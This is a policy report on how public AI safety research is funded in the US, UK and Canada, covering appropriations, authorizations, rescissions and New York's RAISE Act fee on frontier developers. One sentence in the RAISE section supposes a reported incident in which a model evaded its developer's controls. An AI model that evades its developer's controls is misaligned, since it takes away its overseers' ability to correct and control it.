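# Durable funding mechanisms for public AI safety research

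## How public AI safety research is funded now, and what would make it durable

Public AI safety research is government-funded work on how advanced AI systems can fail or cause harm, and how to prevent it. The United States and the United Kingdom set up offices for this work in 2023, and Canada followed in 2024. All three are funded mainly from general government revenue through budgets that a legislature votes on every year, so the research can end without anyone deciding to end it. Other public programmes get steadier funding from multi-year appropriations, fees on a regulated industry, earmarked levies, endowments, bonds, or dues that states owe to an international body. Whether any of these would suit AI safety research depends on what the research consists of, who funds it now, and the legal basis for that funding.

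Much of the effort goes into testing. Staff at a government institute test a model, sometimes before its release, to learn whether it can do things like break into a computer network or help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The tests rely on measurement science, which provides the benchmarks, methods and guidelines that let laboratories compare their results. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains the country's measurement standards, is responsible for both the testing and the measurement science.

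Governments also pay outside researchers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a £5 million Challenge Fund for security research, with grants of up to £200,000 a project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It also leads the Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Canada pledged C$1 million to that project, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. Some public money buys computing time instead. Congress provided $30 million in fiscal 2026 for the US National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students access to computers and datasets, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The programme supports AI research of every kind, not only safety.

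### CAISI and the terms of American budget law

The American testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit inside NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce. Its finances illustrate the basic budget terms.

An authorization is a law that permits a programme and often names a sum for it, but does not provide the money. CAISI has no authorization of its own. It works under NIST's general powers, and no statute sets out its duties, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. H.R. 9363, a House bill, would write the centre into law and authorize $20 million a year for it, but CAISI could not spend that money until Congress also appropriated it.

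An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum from the treasury. NIST receives its regular appropriation through the yearly act for Commerce, Justice and Science. The Senate Appropriations Committee's version of the fiscal 2026 bill uses the standard formula, granting sums "out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated" for the fiscal year ending September 30, 2026. President Trump signed the final act on January 23, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. By then, nearly a third of the fiscal year, which began on October 1, 2025, had passed, including a record-long government shutdown. For fiscal 2025, Congress passed no regular act for NIST. The agency ran all year on a continuing resolution, a law that carries earlier funding forward, and its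 research money stayed flat at $857 million.

The explanatory statement accompanying the 2026 act specifies "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to $10,000,000" of work through CAISI, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Congress therefore capped CAISI's sum without guaranteeing it, a distinction that later accounts tend to omit. House members who wrote to the appropriations committees in April 2026 described the $10 million as allocated to the centre, in a letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports CAISI's funding as $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous fiscal years. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the centre's existing base at $11 million. About $10 million is a fair reading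 of these sources.

Transformer reports that CAISI also has a $10 million loan, split over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. That brings CAISI's funding for the year to about $15 million, a third of it borrowed.

All of CAISI's appropriated money is discretionary spending, which stops unless Congress appropriates it again. Mandatory spending, such as Social Security, continues until Congress changes the law that authorizes it. Research agencies get little mandatory money. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, notes that the National Science Foundation gets a comparatively small mandatory sum from a semiconductor workforce fund, and that the White House has requested $900 million in mandatory money to build the foundation an Antarctic research ship. A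 mandatory $10 million a year would give CAISI no more than it gets today, but the funding would continue even if Congress could not agree on new appropriations.

Even after Congress appropriates money, a rescission can cancel whatever the agency has not yet spent. In fiscal 2025 Congress gave NIST $51 million for AI, and the agency had committed only $38.2 million of it to salaries, contracts and other costs by the end of the year, according to its budget submission. NIST carried the rest forward, leaving a balance that a rescission could cancel.

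CAISI's name and role have changed much more than its budget. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, set up to lead federal work on AI safety and evaluate advanced models. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and that officials explained the new name as a shift towards innovation and standards. By March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, and the security of American systems. In April, Transformer reports, the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. In May, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June, the administration stopped CAISI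 from publishing its assessments of models, though the testing continued.

### The British and Canadian institutes

UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), not a separate body with its own statute. It is funded through the 2025 Spending Review, which sets British government departments' budgets for several years at once. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 through 2029/30. The department describes the later sums as enough to maintain current operations, but they are flat in cash terms, so inflation will reduce what they can buy. At 2% inflation a year, the £60 million of 2029/30 would buy what about £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. DSIT's total research budget grows faster than prices over the same period.

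A four-year plan gives the institute much more notice of its funding than CAISI has, but it doesn't guarantee the money. DSIT calls its figures a guide and says it may move money between years or away from work that disappoints. The department must also ask Parliament for its budget each year, in the DSIT Main Estimate.

Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and its staff at more than three times. The funding ratio seems to include the loan in CAISI's total, since last year's £66 million for UK AISI, or $88 million at roughly $1.33 to the pound, is almost six times $15 million. This year's £60 million, or about $80 million, is a little over five times CAISI's total and eight times what Congress appropriated.

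Canada's institute, which confusingly shares the abbreviation CAISI, started in November 2024 with 

 an initial budget of C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). It too is an office within a ministry. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) explains that the ministry runs policy and international work itself and sends the research elsewhere. A contribution agreement with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a research charity, pays for projects that academics propose, while the National Research Council, a federal laboratory, carries out projects that the government directs.

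In its new AI strategy of June 2026, the government promised the institute C$50 million, partly to expand its model evaluations. It is hard to tell how much of this is new, so the sum could double the institute's budget or mostly repeat funding it already had. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) notes that the strategy mixes new measures with ones already announced, and the Canadian Press, in Narcity's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*, found that it gave few timelines.

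### Four questions about durability

A funding source can be durable in one respect and fragile in another, so it helps to put four separate questions to each mechanism.

CAISI's funding can stop without anyone acting, because its authority to spend new money lapses if Congress passes neither an appropriation nor a stopgap. Mandatory spending would continue unless opponents passed a law to end it. In Britain and Canada, ministers can shrink a multi-year plan without new legislation, but they have to make the decision and answer for it.

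CAISI's funding commitment runs for one year, the British plan for four and the original Canadian budget for five. The length matters most for hiring. Under NIST's fiscal 2027 request, new AI research scientists would earn between about $144,000 and $169,000, well below what they can earn at an AI company. A centre that knows its budget only a year ahead cannot easily offer job security to make up for the lower pay.

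All three institutes draw on general revenue. A government can borrow when tax receipts fall, so a recession does not cut their budgets automatically, but it does make legislators look for savings. Revenue from a levy on AI companies' sales could fall without a vote in a bad year for the industry, and an endowment loses value when markets fall.

Congress has been fairly strict about letting agencies redirect money. The 2026 act bars them from cutting a programme's staff or funding by more than 5% without congressional approval, MeriTalk reported. Such rules protect a programme's budget better than its purpose. In its 2027 submission, NIST told Congress that CAISI would publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models that year if it received a $16 million increase, and four if it did not. The administration's halt to publication in June did not reduce CAISI's appropriation, but it stopped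 the output by which NIST had proposed to measure the centre.

### What a longer term is worth

Longer funding commitments make a research programme more likely to last because it faces fewer renewals. Suppose a programme needs ten years, already has its first term of funding, and the legislature has an 85% chance of approving each renewal. With annual funding, the programme must survive nine renewals, so its chance of lasting all ten years is 0.85⁹, or about 23%. With five-year funding, it faces only one renewal, so its chance is 85%.

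| Length of each term | Renewals needed in ten years | Chance of ten full years | Average years funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 | 23% | 5.4 |
| 2 years | 4 | 52% | 7.4 |
| 5 years | 1 | 85% | 9.3 |

The 85% is an assumption, not an estimate for CAISI or any other institute. The calculations also assume that each decision is independent, that a programme never regains lost funding, and that nobody cancels a term midway.

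The assumption that the votes are independent is probably the weakest of these. A legislature that has renewed a programme three times has shown support for it and will probably renew it again. In the extreme case, where one underlying attitude decides all nine votes, annual funding would survive the decade 85% of the time, the same as five-year funding. The real advantage of five-year funding is between zero and the full gap in the table, and it is largest where political control changes often.

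A five-year commitment may also be harder to win than a one-year one, because legislators have to give up more control. But once the first term is secured, the five-year programme does better over the decade if its one renewal has more than a 23% chance of being approved.

Mid-term cancellation does more damage. If the legislature or the executive has a 5% chance of ending the funding at each of the decade's eight year-ends that fall within a five-year term, the programme's chance of lasting the decade drops from 85% to about 56%. That is still more than twice the figure for annual funding, but a good part of the benefit is lost. How much survives in practice depends on how hard the law makes it to take back money already promised.

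## Multi-year and mandatory appropriations

Congress has four main ways to commit money to a programme for more than a year. From weakest to strongest, they are a multi-year authorization, an appropriation that stays available for several years, an advance appropriation, and mandatory spending. They differ mostly in who has to act to stop the money. A decade of figures shows how well Congress has kept such commitments under two large science laws, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

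### What it takes to stop the money

An authorization releases no money, so a later Congress can end the funding a multi-year authorization promised if it simply doesn't appropriate the money. Still, a statute that requires an office to exist makes it harder for a president to close it permanently, and an authorized amount gives appropriators who want to fund the office an official figure to cite. An authorization also adds nothing to the deficit on paper, so its sponsors don't have to find savings to offset it.

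An agency normally has until the end of the fiscal year to commit an appropriation, after which any uncommitted money expires. Congress can set a later deadline, or none. *H.R. 8845* (2026), the House Appropriations Committee's bill to fund the Commerce Department in fiscal 2027, contains all three arrangements. The Census Bureau would have one year to commit $288.5 million for current surveys. The department's economic statisticians would have until September 30, 2028, to commit $119.5 million. NIST's $1 billion research account would "remain available until expended". Foreign aid bills vary the deadline within a single account. In the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill, American HIV programmes abroad get five years, most other global health work gets two, and the vaccine alliance Gavi gets one, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations*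 (2026).

A later deadline lets an agency spread a sum over more time, but it adds no money. CAISI already has a later deadline because its funding sits in NIST's research account. NIST carried over roughly $13 million from fiscal 2025. At the rate it committed AI funds that year, the balance would last about four months, enough to get through a long shutdown but not a year without an appropriation. Congress would have to pass a rescission to take the balance away.

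An advance appropriation is money that Congress provides now but an agency can spend only from a later fiscal year. Congress has funded most veterans' medical care this way since a 2009 law, and it extended the method to the Indian Health Service from fiscal 2024. Both health systems kept their clinics open during the 43-day shutdown of October and November 2025. The money arrives on schedule unless a later Congress passes a law to cancel it. This protection is usually short because most advance appropriations reach only one or two years ahead. Congress's budget rules also tend to restrict advance appropriations to a short list of accounts, so NIST's research account would need a place on that list or a waiver.

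To stop mandatory spending, opponents have to amend the law that provides it, which takes majorities in both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, but budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain spending, revenue and debt-limit changes by a simple majority, as MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* explains. Congress can use reconciliation to cut mandatory programmes but not ordinary yearly appropriations. In July 2025, Republicans used it to cancel unspent climate and energy money that Democrats had enacted by the same route in 2022. Mandatory funding is therefore the hardest kind to lose through inaction, but a party that controls the White House and both chambers can end it without votes from the other party.

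Mandatory funding can also be temporary. Since the late 1990s, the Special Diabetes Program has provided mandatory funding for type 1 diabetes research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) through a series of time-limited extensions. Congress set the sum at $150 million a year in 2004 and kept it there through 2023, an unusually long run for a research programme. Consumer prices rose by about 60% over that period, so the last $150 million bought roughly what $93 million had bought at the start. Congress never had to vote for this cut in purchasing power, which indexing the sum to prices would have prevented.

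The main obstacle to mandatory funding is its official cost estimate. Congressional scorekeepers count ten years of spending when a bill creates a mandatory programme, so $20 million a year for CAISI would appear as $200 million, and $100 million a year as $1 billion. Sponsors would normally have to offset that with savings or taxes, or persuade Congress to waive the requirement.

Appropriators also resist losing control of the money. For fiscal 2027, the administration asked for $350 billion in defence funding through reconciliation, including $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. According to MeriTalk, Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the requested mandatory money into their yearly bill, and the Republican majority argued that regular appropriations would be more stable and predictable. House appropriators called the reconciliation strategy "risky and uncoordinated".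 Much of the money in dispute was for one-time investments, so the comparison with a permanent research office is weaker. Even so, the dispute suggests that a mandatory appropriation for CAISI would meet opposition from the committees that now fund it, including members who support its work.

### The Cures Act's ten-year schedule

The 21st Century Cures Act authorized $4.8 billion for NIH over fiscal years 2017 to 2026. The money was for cancer research, a large study of genes and health, regenerative medicine, and the BRAIN Initiative, which develops tools for recording and mapping brain activity. Congress offset part of the Act's cost by cutting the Prevention and Public Health Fund.

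The arrangement fell between an authorization and an advance appropriation. The Act placed each year's instalment in a dedicated account, but NIH could not spend it until Congress released it in an annual appropriations act. Congress could have withheld an instalment but had little reason to, because money released from the account did not count against the legal caps on discretionary spending and so took nothing from other agencies. Appropriators released every instalment for the Cures programmes through fiscal 2025.

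The amounts varied widely from year to year, however, and the effect on the BRAIN Initiative was severe.

| Fiscal year | All Cures Act money for NIH ($ million) | BRAIN instalment | BRAIN regular budget | BRAIN total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 352 | 10 | 250 | 260 |
| 2018 | 496 | 86 | 314 | 400 |
| 2019 | 711 | 115 | 314 | 429 |
| 2020 | 492 | 140 | 360 | 500 |
| 2021 | 404 | 100 | 460 | 560 |
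| 2022 | 496 | 152 | 468 | 620 |
| 2023 | 1,085 | 450 | 230 | 680 |
| 2024 | 407 | 172 | 230 | 402 |
| 2025 | 127 | 91 | 230 | 321 |

For the first six years, BRAIN's regular budget grew or held steady alongside the instalments. In 2021, when the instalment fell by $40 million, Congress raised the regular budget by $100 million. In 2023, the instalment almost tripled, to $450 million, and Congress cut the regular budget by about half. The programme's total still rose by 10%, so the cut did little harm that year.

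The harm came in 2024, when the instalment fell by $278 million, as scheduled in 2016, and Congress left the regular budget at its reduced level. Tight spending caps adopted in 2023 made the gap hard to fill. BRAIN's total budget fell by 41% in 2024 and by a further 20% in 2025. If Congress had kept the regular budget at its 2022 level of $468 million, the total would have fallen by 6% in 2024, to $640 million.

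Congress had absorbed an earlier dip without trouble, so the schedule alone doesn't explain the collapse. The large 2023 instalment also made it easy for appropriators to cut BRAIN's regular budget, and restoring that budget then meant finding money elsewhere. The law could have reduced the danger by paying BRAIN equal instalments of about $151 million a year and by requiring a minimum regular budget, which would have stopped Congress from replacing regular funding with the instalments.

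When a ten-year commitment ends, the programme has to replace a large part of its budget all at once. BRAIN's share for fiscal 2026 was $195 million, more than double the year before, and the schedule provides nothing for fiscal 2027.

### Authorized and actual budgets under the CHIPS and Science Act

The CHIPS and Science Act appropriated $52.7 billion for semiconductors but mostly just authorized funding for science. The largest part of the semiconductor money, $39 billion in incentives for chip factories, came as $19 billion for fiscal 2022 and $5 billion for each of the next four years. Those later sums were advance appropriations, which the Commerce Department received without a new vote. The Act also authorized $81 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF) from fiscal 2023 to 2027, on a path that would have roughly doubled the agency's yearly budget.

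| Fiscal year | NSF authorized ($ billion) | NSF appropriated ($ billion) | Share appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.9 | 9.9 | 83% |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 9.1 | 58% |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 9.1 | 54% |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 8.75 | 49% |

Over the four years, NSF received about $25 billion less than the Act had authorized. Its budget fell while the authorized amount rose. By 2026, Congress was appropriating less than half the authorized amount, which it could do without repealing any part of the Act.

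The authorization may have helped protect NSF's budget. In its fiscal 2026 request, the administration asked Congress to cut NSF by 57%, and Congress instead agreed on $8.8 billion, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. Members who wanted to protect the agency could point to a law that called for twice as much. But it's hard to show that this made a difference. Congress also rejected deep cuts at NASA and the Energy Department in the same package, so broad support for research explains the outcome at least as well.

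The fiscal 2027 debate has begun from an even lower base. The Act authorizes $18.9 billion for NSF. The president again proposed a cut, this time of nearly 55%, and the House bill would provide $7.0 billion, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), a briefing from an association that lobbies for social science. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $8.8 billion, which is still less than half the authorized amount.

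The semiconductor funding was far more secure. Congress never had to vote on it again, and companies could plan factories around it. The executive branch could still try to take it back, and in 2025 it moved to reclaim up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the non-profit that the previous administration had chosen to run a national chip research centre.

### H.R. 9363 and CAISI's budget for fiscal 2027

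The main US proposal for AI safety research is a multi-year authorization. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored H.R. 9363 to write CAISI into law. He has argued that it is unhealthy for every new administration to create its own agency for this work and that the centre needs a long-term mission.

The text he offered in committee, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and require the Commerce Secretary to maintain it within NIST. The centre would have no power to regulate. It would have to set up a process for voluntary testing agreements with developers, evaluate American and foreign systems, and report to Congress every year on its budget and goals.

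Two provisions address problems that money alone would not solve. The Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. The director could also publish evaluations at his or her discretion, which would give the centre a legal basis for the work that the administration stopped in June. But the Secretary would appoint the director, so the administration would keep considerable influence over what the centre published.

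The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, about twice what CAISI gets now. At the committee's meeting on June 25, 2026, Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He then withdrew it, saying it was not yet possible to know how much the centre would need. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also favoured a higher figure but did not want the funding question to hold up the bill. FedScoop reported that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte that CAISI could benefit from more resources, partly to attract skilled people for "tours of duty" in government.

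There was little open disagreement about whether CAISI needs more money. The amount authorized still matters, because a low figure can become an informal ceiling. NIST has requested an increase for fiscal 2027 that would bring the centre's budget to about $27 million, which is already more than the $20 million in the bill. An authorization of $100 million would allow a budget somewhat larger than UK AISI's.

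NSF's experience suggests treating either number with caution. If Congress appropriated the same share of CAISI's authorization as it did of NSF's in fiscal 2026, a $20 million authorization would produce just under $10 million, roughly CAISI's current budget, and a $100 million authorization would produce $49 million. These figures are only illustrative. Doubling CAISI's budget would cost only a little over 0.1% of what Congress spends on NSF, and a small office with support from both parties may well get closer to its authorized sum.

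The centre's legal mandate would also be temporary. In the text Obernolte offered, the whole section expires five years after enactment. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the mandate would end in December 2031, about nine months before the end of the last fiscal year for which the bill authorizes money. NIST could presumably keep running the centre under its general powers, as it does now, but Congress would have to renew the law to preserve the centre's legal protections.

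The committee approved the bill 29–0. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that neither this bill nor any other AI bill from the same package had reached the House floor by September 17. Obernolte hoped to combine them into one bill that could get a floor vote in December. A separate U.S. Senate bill, S. 3952, has its own section on the centre, and the two chambers would have to agree on a single text.

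Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. A Democratic chair would therefore decide when the science committee takes up the reintroduced proposal. Lofgren's support suggests that the proposal could survive the change, but the new majority may prefer a different bill.

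An authorization would still leave funding to the annual spending bills. In an April letter to House appropriators, 26 organisations asked Congress to raise funding for NIST and CAISI but did not propose a figure. The signatories of the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation posted, included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday.

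The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill in May by 32 votes to 28, according to the University of Washington's *CJS Bill Clears House Appropriations Committee*. The bill would give NIST's research account $1 billion but reserve about $275 million of that for local projects that individual members requested. That leaves $725 million for NIST's own research and measurement programmes, a cut of $119 million according to the committee's Democrats. The paragraph on NIST does not mention CAISI, so the centre would have to compete for funding from a smaller budget.

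The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its bill on November 12. The bill's summary lists $1.1 billion for NIST and names AI as one of the fields the money should support, again without a separate sum for CAISI. The House bill's three NIST accounts add up to $1.3 billion, but the two totals may not cover the same things because the Senate summary does not break its figure down.

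It isn't unusual for bill text to omit an office as small as CAISI. Congress set the centre's fiscal 2026 cap in the explanatory statement, which directs the agency but does not normally have the force of law. Congress can give such a statement more weight. According to KFF, the Senate's fiscal 2027 foreign aid bill requires the government to spend at least the amounts in certain tables of its explanatory statement. A similar clause for CAISI would turn its cap into a guaranteed minimum. The clause would last only a year, but it would cost nothing extra and would not need a new authorization.

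The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that by mid-November the Senate committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced whether the committee would meet to debate its bills, and that the government was running on a continuing resolution due to expire on December 11. CAISI therefore began another fiscal year at about $10 million, generally barred from starting new programmes and unsure whether it would get the increase it had requested.

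### The British alternative

UK AISI's four-year settlement totals £240 million, or about $320 million. H.R. 9363 would authorize $120 million over six years, but Congress would still have to appropriate each part of it.

The settlement has no more legal force than an American authorization, but the plans in it are much more likely to be funded. The ministers who make a spending plan usually command the majority in Parliament that approves the yearly budget, and Parliament almost never rejects a budget request. Britain also has no equivalent of a government shutdown, because Parliament votes part of the next year's money in advance, usually a little under half, so that departments can keep working until it approves the full budget. In the United States, one party can hold the White House while another controls a chamber of Congress, and a disagreement between them can block funding.

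The risk in Britain is that ministers change their minds. The Treasury plans a spending review every two years and can use the next one, in 2027, to reset the later years of the current plan. Britain must also hold a general election by August 2029, a few months into the settlement's final year, and a new government could replace that year's figure. UK AISI can probably rely on its £60 million for the first two years and can reasonably expect it for the rest. That still gives it about two years more certainty than CAISI has.

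A system like this would be hard to reproduce in the United States. The president can propose a four-year plan for CAISI, but Congress decides what to spend and does not have to follow the plan. An advance appropriation is the closest American substitute, because the funding continues unless Congress acts to stop it.

### Rescission and withheld funds since 2025

The four American funding mechanisms depend on money staying available once Congress has enacted it and on the executive branch spending it. Both have become less reliable since 2025.

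Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who does not want to spend an appropriation can ask Congress to rescind it and can withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session in the meantime. If Congress does not agree within that time, the administration must release the funds. A rescission bill that follows this procedure needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while an appropriation usually needs 60 votes, so it can be easier to cancel the money than to provide it.

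In July 2025, Congress used the rescission procedure to cancel about $9 billion. Most of it was foreign aid, but $1.1 billion was for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which supported public radio and television stations. Congress had funded the corporation two years in advance since the 1970s to protect it from political pressure. The Senate passed the rescission 51 to 48, and the corporation lost its money for fiscal 2026 and 2027. It announced in August that it would close. Advance appropriations had worked for about half a century, but they gave almost no protection once the president and a narrow majority in each chamber wanted to end the funding.

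Large unspent balances are an especially easy target for cancellation. In 2022, Congress gave the Internal Revenue Service about $80 billion to spend over roughly ten years. By March 2025, it had taken back about $42 billion, mostly through ordinary spending bills that used the cancelled money to offset other costs. CAISI's balances are far too small to yield much in savings, but a $1 billion fund meant to last a decade would attract more interest.

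The president has also stopped spending without the consent of Congress. In late August 2025, the administration proposed to rescind $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The money could expire when the fiscal year ended on September 30, before the 45 days Congress had to consider the request ran out. This tactic is known as a pocket rescission, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, considers it illegal. On September 26, the Supreme Court nevertheless allowed the administration to keep about $4 billion frozen while a lawsuit over the freeze continued. The majority thought that the 1974 Act probably prevents aid groups from suing to enforce it, which would leave few people able to challenge a pocket rescission in court.

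NIST's research money has some protection because it does not expire, so an administration cannot make it lapse by delaying spending. But without a deadline, officials can delay for a long time before anyone can prove that they intend to withhold the money. With one-year money, any withholding becomes clear by September 30, but the funds may then be lost.

Research agencies have already faced both kinds of interference. In August 2025, the GAO concluded that NIH had broken the 1974 Act by withholding research funds. FedScoop reported that the administration tried to cancel and re-award Commerce Department grants under the regional Tech Hubs programme. Congress responded with tighter rules in the fiscal 2026 act. Besides limiting cuts to a programme to 5%, the act bars agencies from using "general savings", including savings from staff reductions, to alter programmes that Congress approved,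 according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. These rules make a quiet cut harder to defend, but they work only if the executive branch obeys them or someone with standing sues.

Rescissions need majorities in both chambers, and the newly elected Democratic majorities that take office in January 2027 are unlikely to approve many of a Republican president's requests. Delaying or withholding funds needs no vote, so it will probably be the greater danger to enacted funding for the next two years.

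A research office can reduce the risk of losing money to a rescission by committing it quickly, since a rescission normally cancels only uncommitted funds. Suppose CAISI had $6 million a year for outside research and each project cost $200,000 a year for three years. If it paid for projects one year at a time, it could start 30 at once, but all of them would depend on the next two appropriations. If it committed the full $600,000 to each project upfront, it could start only 10 a year and would reach 30 in the third year, but those projects would have their money even if Congress cancelled the programme. However, the agency funding the projects could still end them early. In 2025, NSF terminated more than 1,500 grants, many of them partway through the research.

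## Fees that fund an oversight office

When the companies an office oversees pay for it through fees, cutting the office saves taxpayers little, which removes a common reason for cutting it. How long the funding lasts depends on five details of the law: which companies pay, who sets the total, how the companies divide it, who holds the money, and whether the office can spend it without a new appropriation. New York has settled some of these details for frontier AI and left others open.

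### New York's assessment on large developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will administer the act.

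The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires only "large frontier developers" to pay for this work. These are companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. DFS must charge them "in pro rata shares" for the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without paying their share.

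The penalty for not paying is less clear. After a hearing, DIGIT can impose "an amount equal to the assessments owed". If that amount is added to the assessment, a company that refuses to pay owes twice as much, but if it is only the unpaid sum, the company loses little by waiting.

The Act does not cap the total or any company's share, and it gives no formula for dividing the cost. DFS has precedents for both a set formula and case-by-case discretion. Under its general assessment law, insurers pay in proportion to their premiums, while banks and virtual-currency firms pay in whatever proportions the superintendent considers "just and reasonable", according to New York State Senate's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department* (2022). The "just and reasonable" standard also applies to pharmacy benefit managers, which run drug coverage for insurers, according to Public.Law's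 *N.Y. Insurance Law Section 2914* (2022). The words "pro rata" suggest that AI developers should get a formula, but DFS has to choose one. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from late 2026, advises developers to track their assessments but gives no formula.

Depending on the choice, a company's bill could be many times larger or smaller. Suppose that administering the Act costs $10 million a year, about what CAISI receives, and that five companies qualify. The companies below are invented.

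| Company | Revenue ($ billion) | Frontier models | Bill by revenue | Equal bills | Bill by number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 2 | $5,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| B | 300 | 3 | $3,750,000 | $2,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| C | 70 | 3 | $875,000 | $2,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| D | 29 | 1 | $362,500 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| E | 1 | 1 | $12,500 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

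If every company received the same bill, company E would pay 0.2% of its revenue and company A 0.0005%. A formula based on revenue would charge small companies less, but it would charge a conglomerate partly for advertising or retail sales unrelated to frontier models. DFS could avoid that by counting only AI revenue, if companies reported it consistently.

The office collects $10 million under any of these formulas, even if a company stops qualifying. Without company C, for example, an equal split would charge the other four companies $2.5 million each instead of $2 million. Revenue from a tax on tokens or revenue, by contrast, would change with sales. The fee's main weakness is that few companies pay it, so each departure raises the bill for the rest and gives them more reason to lobby for a smaller office.

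Even with the fee, DIGIT depends on the yearly budget vote. The New York State Department of Financial Services told lawmakers in 2025 that assessments on regulated companies covered its whole budget. But New York's constitution forbids spending from state funds without an appropriation, and the legislature sets the department's spending in its annual budget bills. If lawmakers appropriated nothing for DIGIT, the office could be unable to spend even if companies were willing to pay the fee.

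DIGIT is also starting work before it can rely on the assessments. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026, with DFS staff already preparing for the law. The office opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Insurers and banks may have been covering some of the early costs through their own assessments. The new charge also cannot pay for everything DIGIT does. In her testimony in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* (2026), Asrow, the department's acting superintendent, described a central body for "digital safety and technological governance", which is a much wider job than administering one AI law.

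### Whether the assessment could pay for research

RAISE assessments may cover only the cost of administering the Act, and the Act gives DIGIT no duty or power to fund research. Some research by DIGIT's own staff would fit within that limit, because DIGIT has to review incident reports and, from 2028, publish an annual report that can include any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety. For example, staff could reasonably investigate how a model evaded its developer's controls in a reported incident. A grant programme for university work on alignment would be much harder to justify as administration.

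New York's courts have interpreted broadly what a regulatory fee can cover. *New York Ins. Assn., Inc. v State of New York* (Clark, 2016), a state appeals court decision, defines a tax as a charge for the general costs of government and a fee as a charge on those who use or benefit from a particular programme. Whatever lawmakers call it, a charge counts as a tax if the spending it funds is not reasonably necessary to the agency's regulatory purposes, or if the payers are not the main or proportionate beneficiaries.

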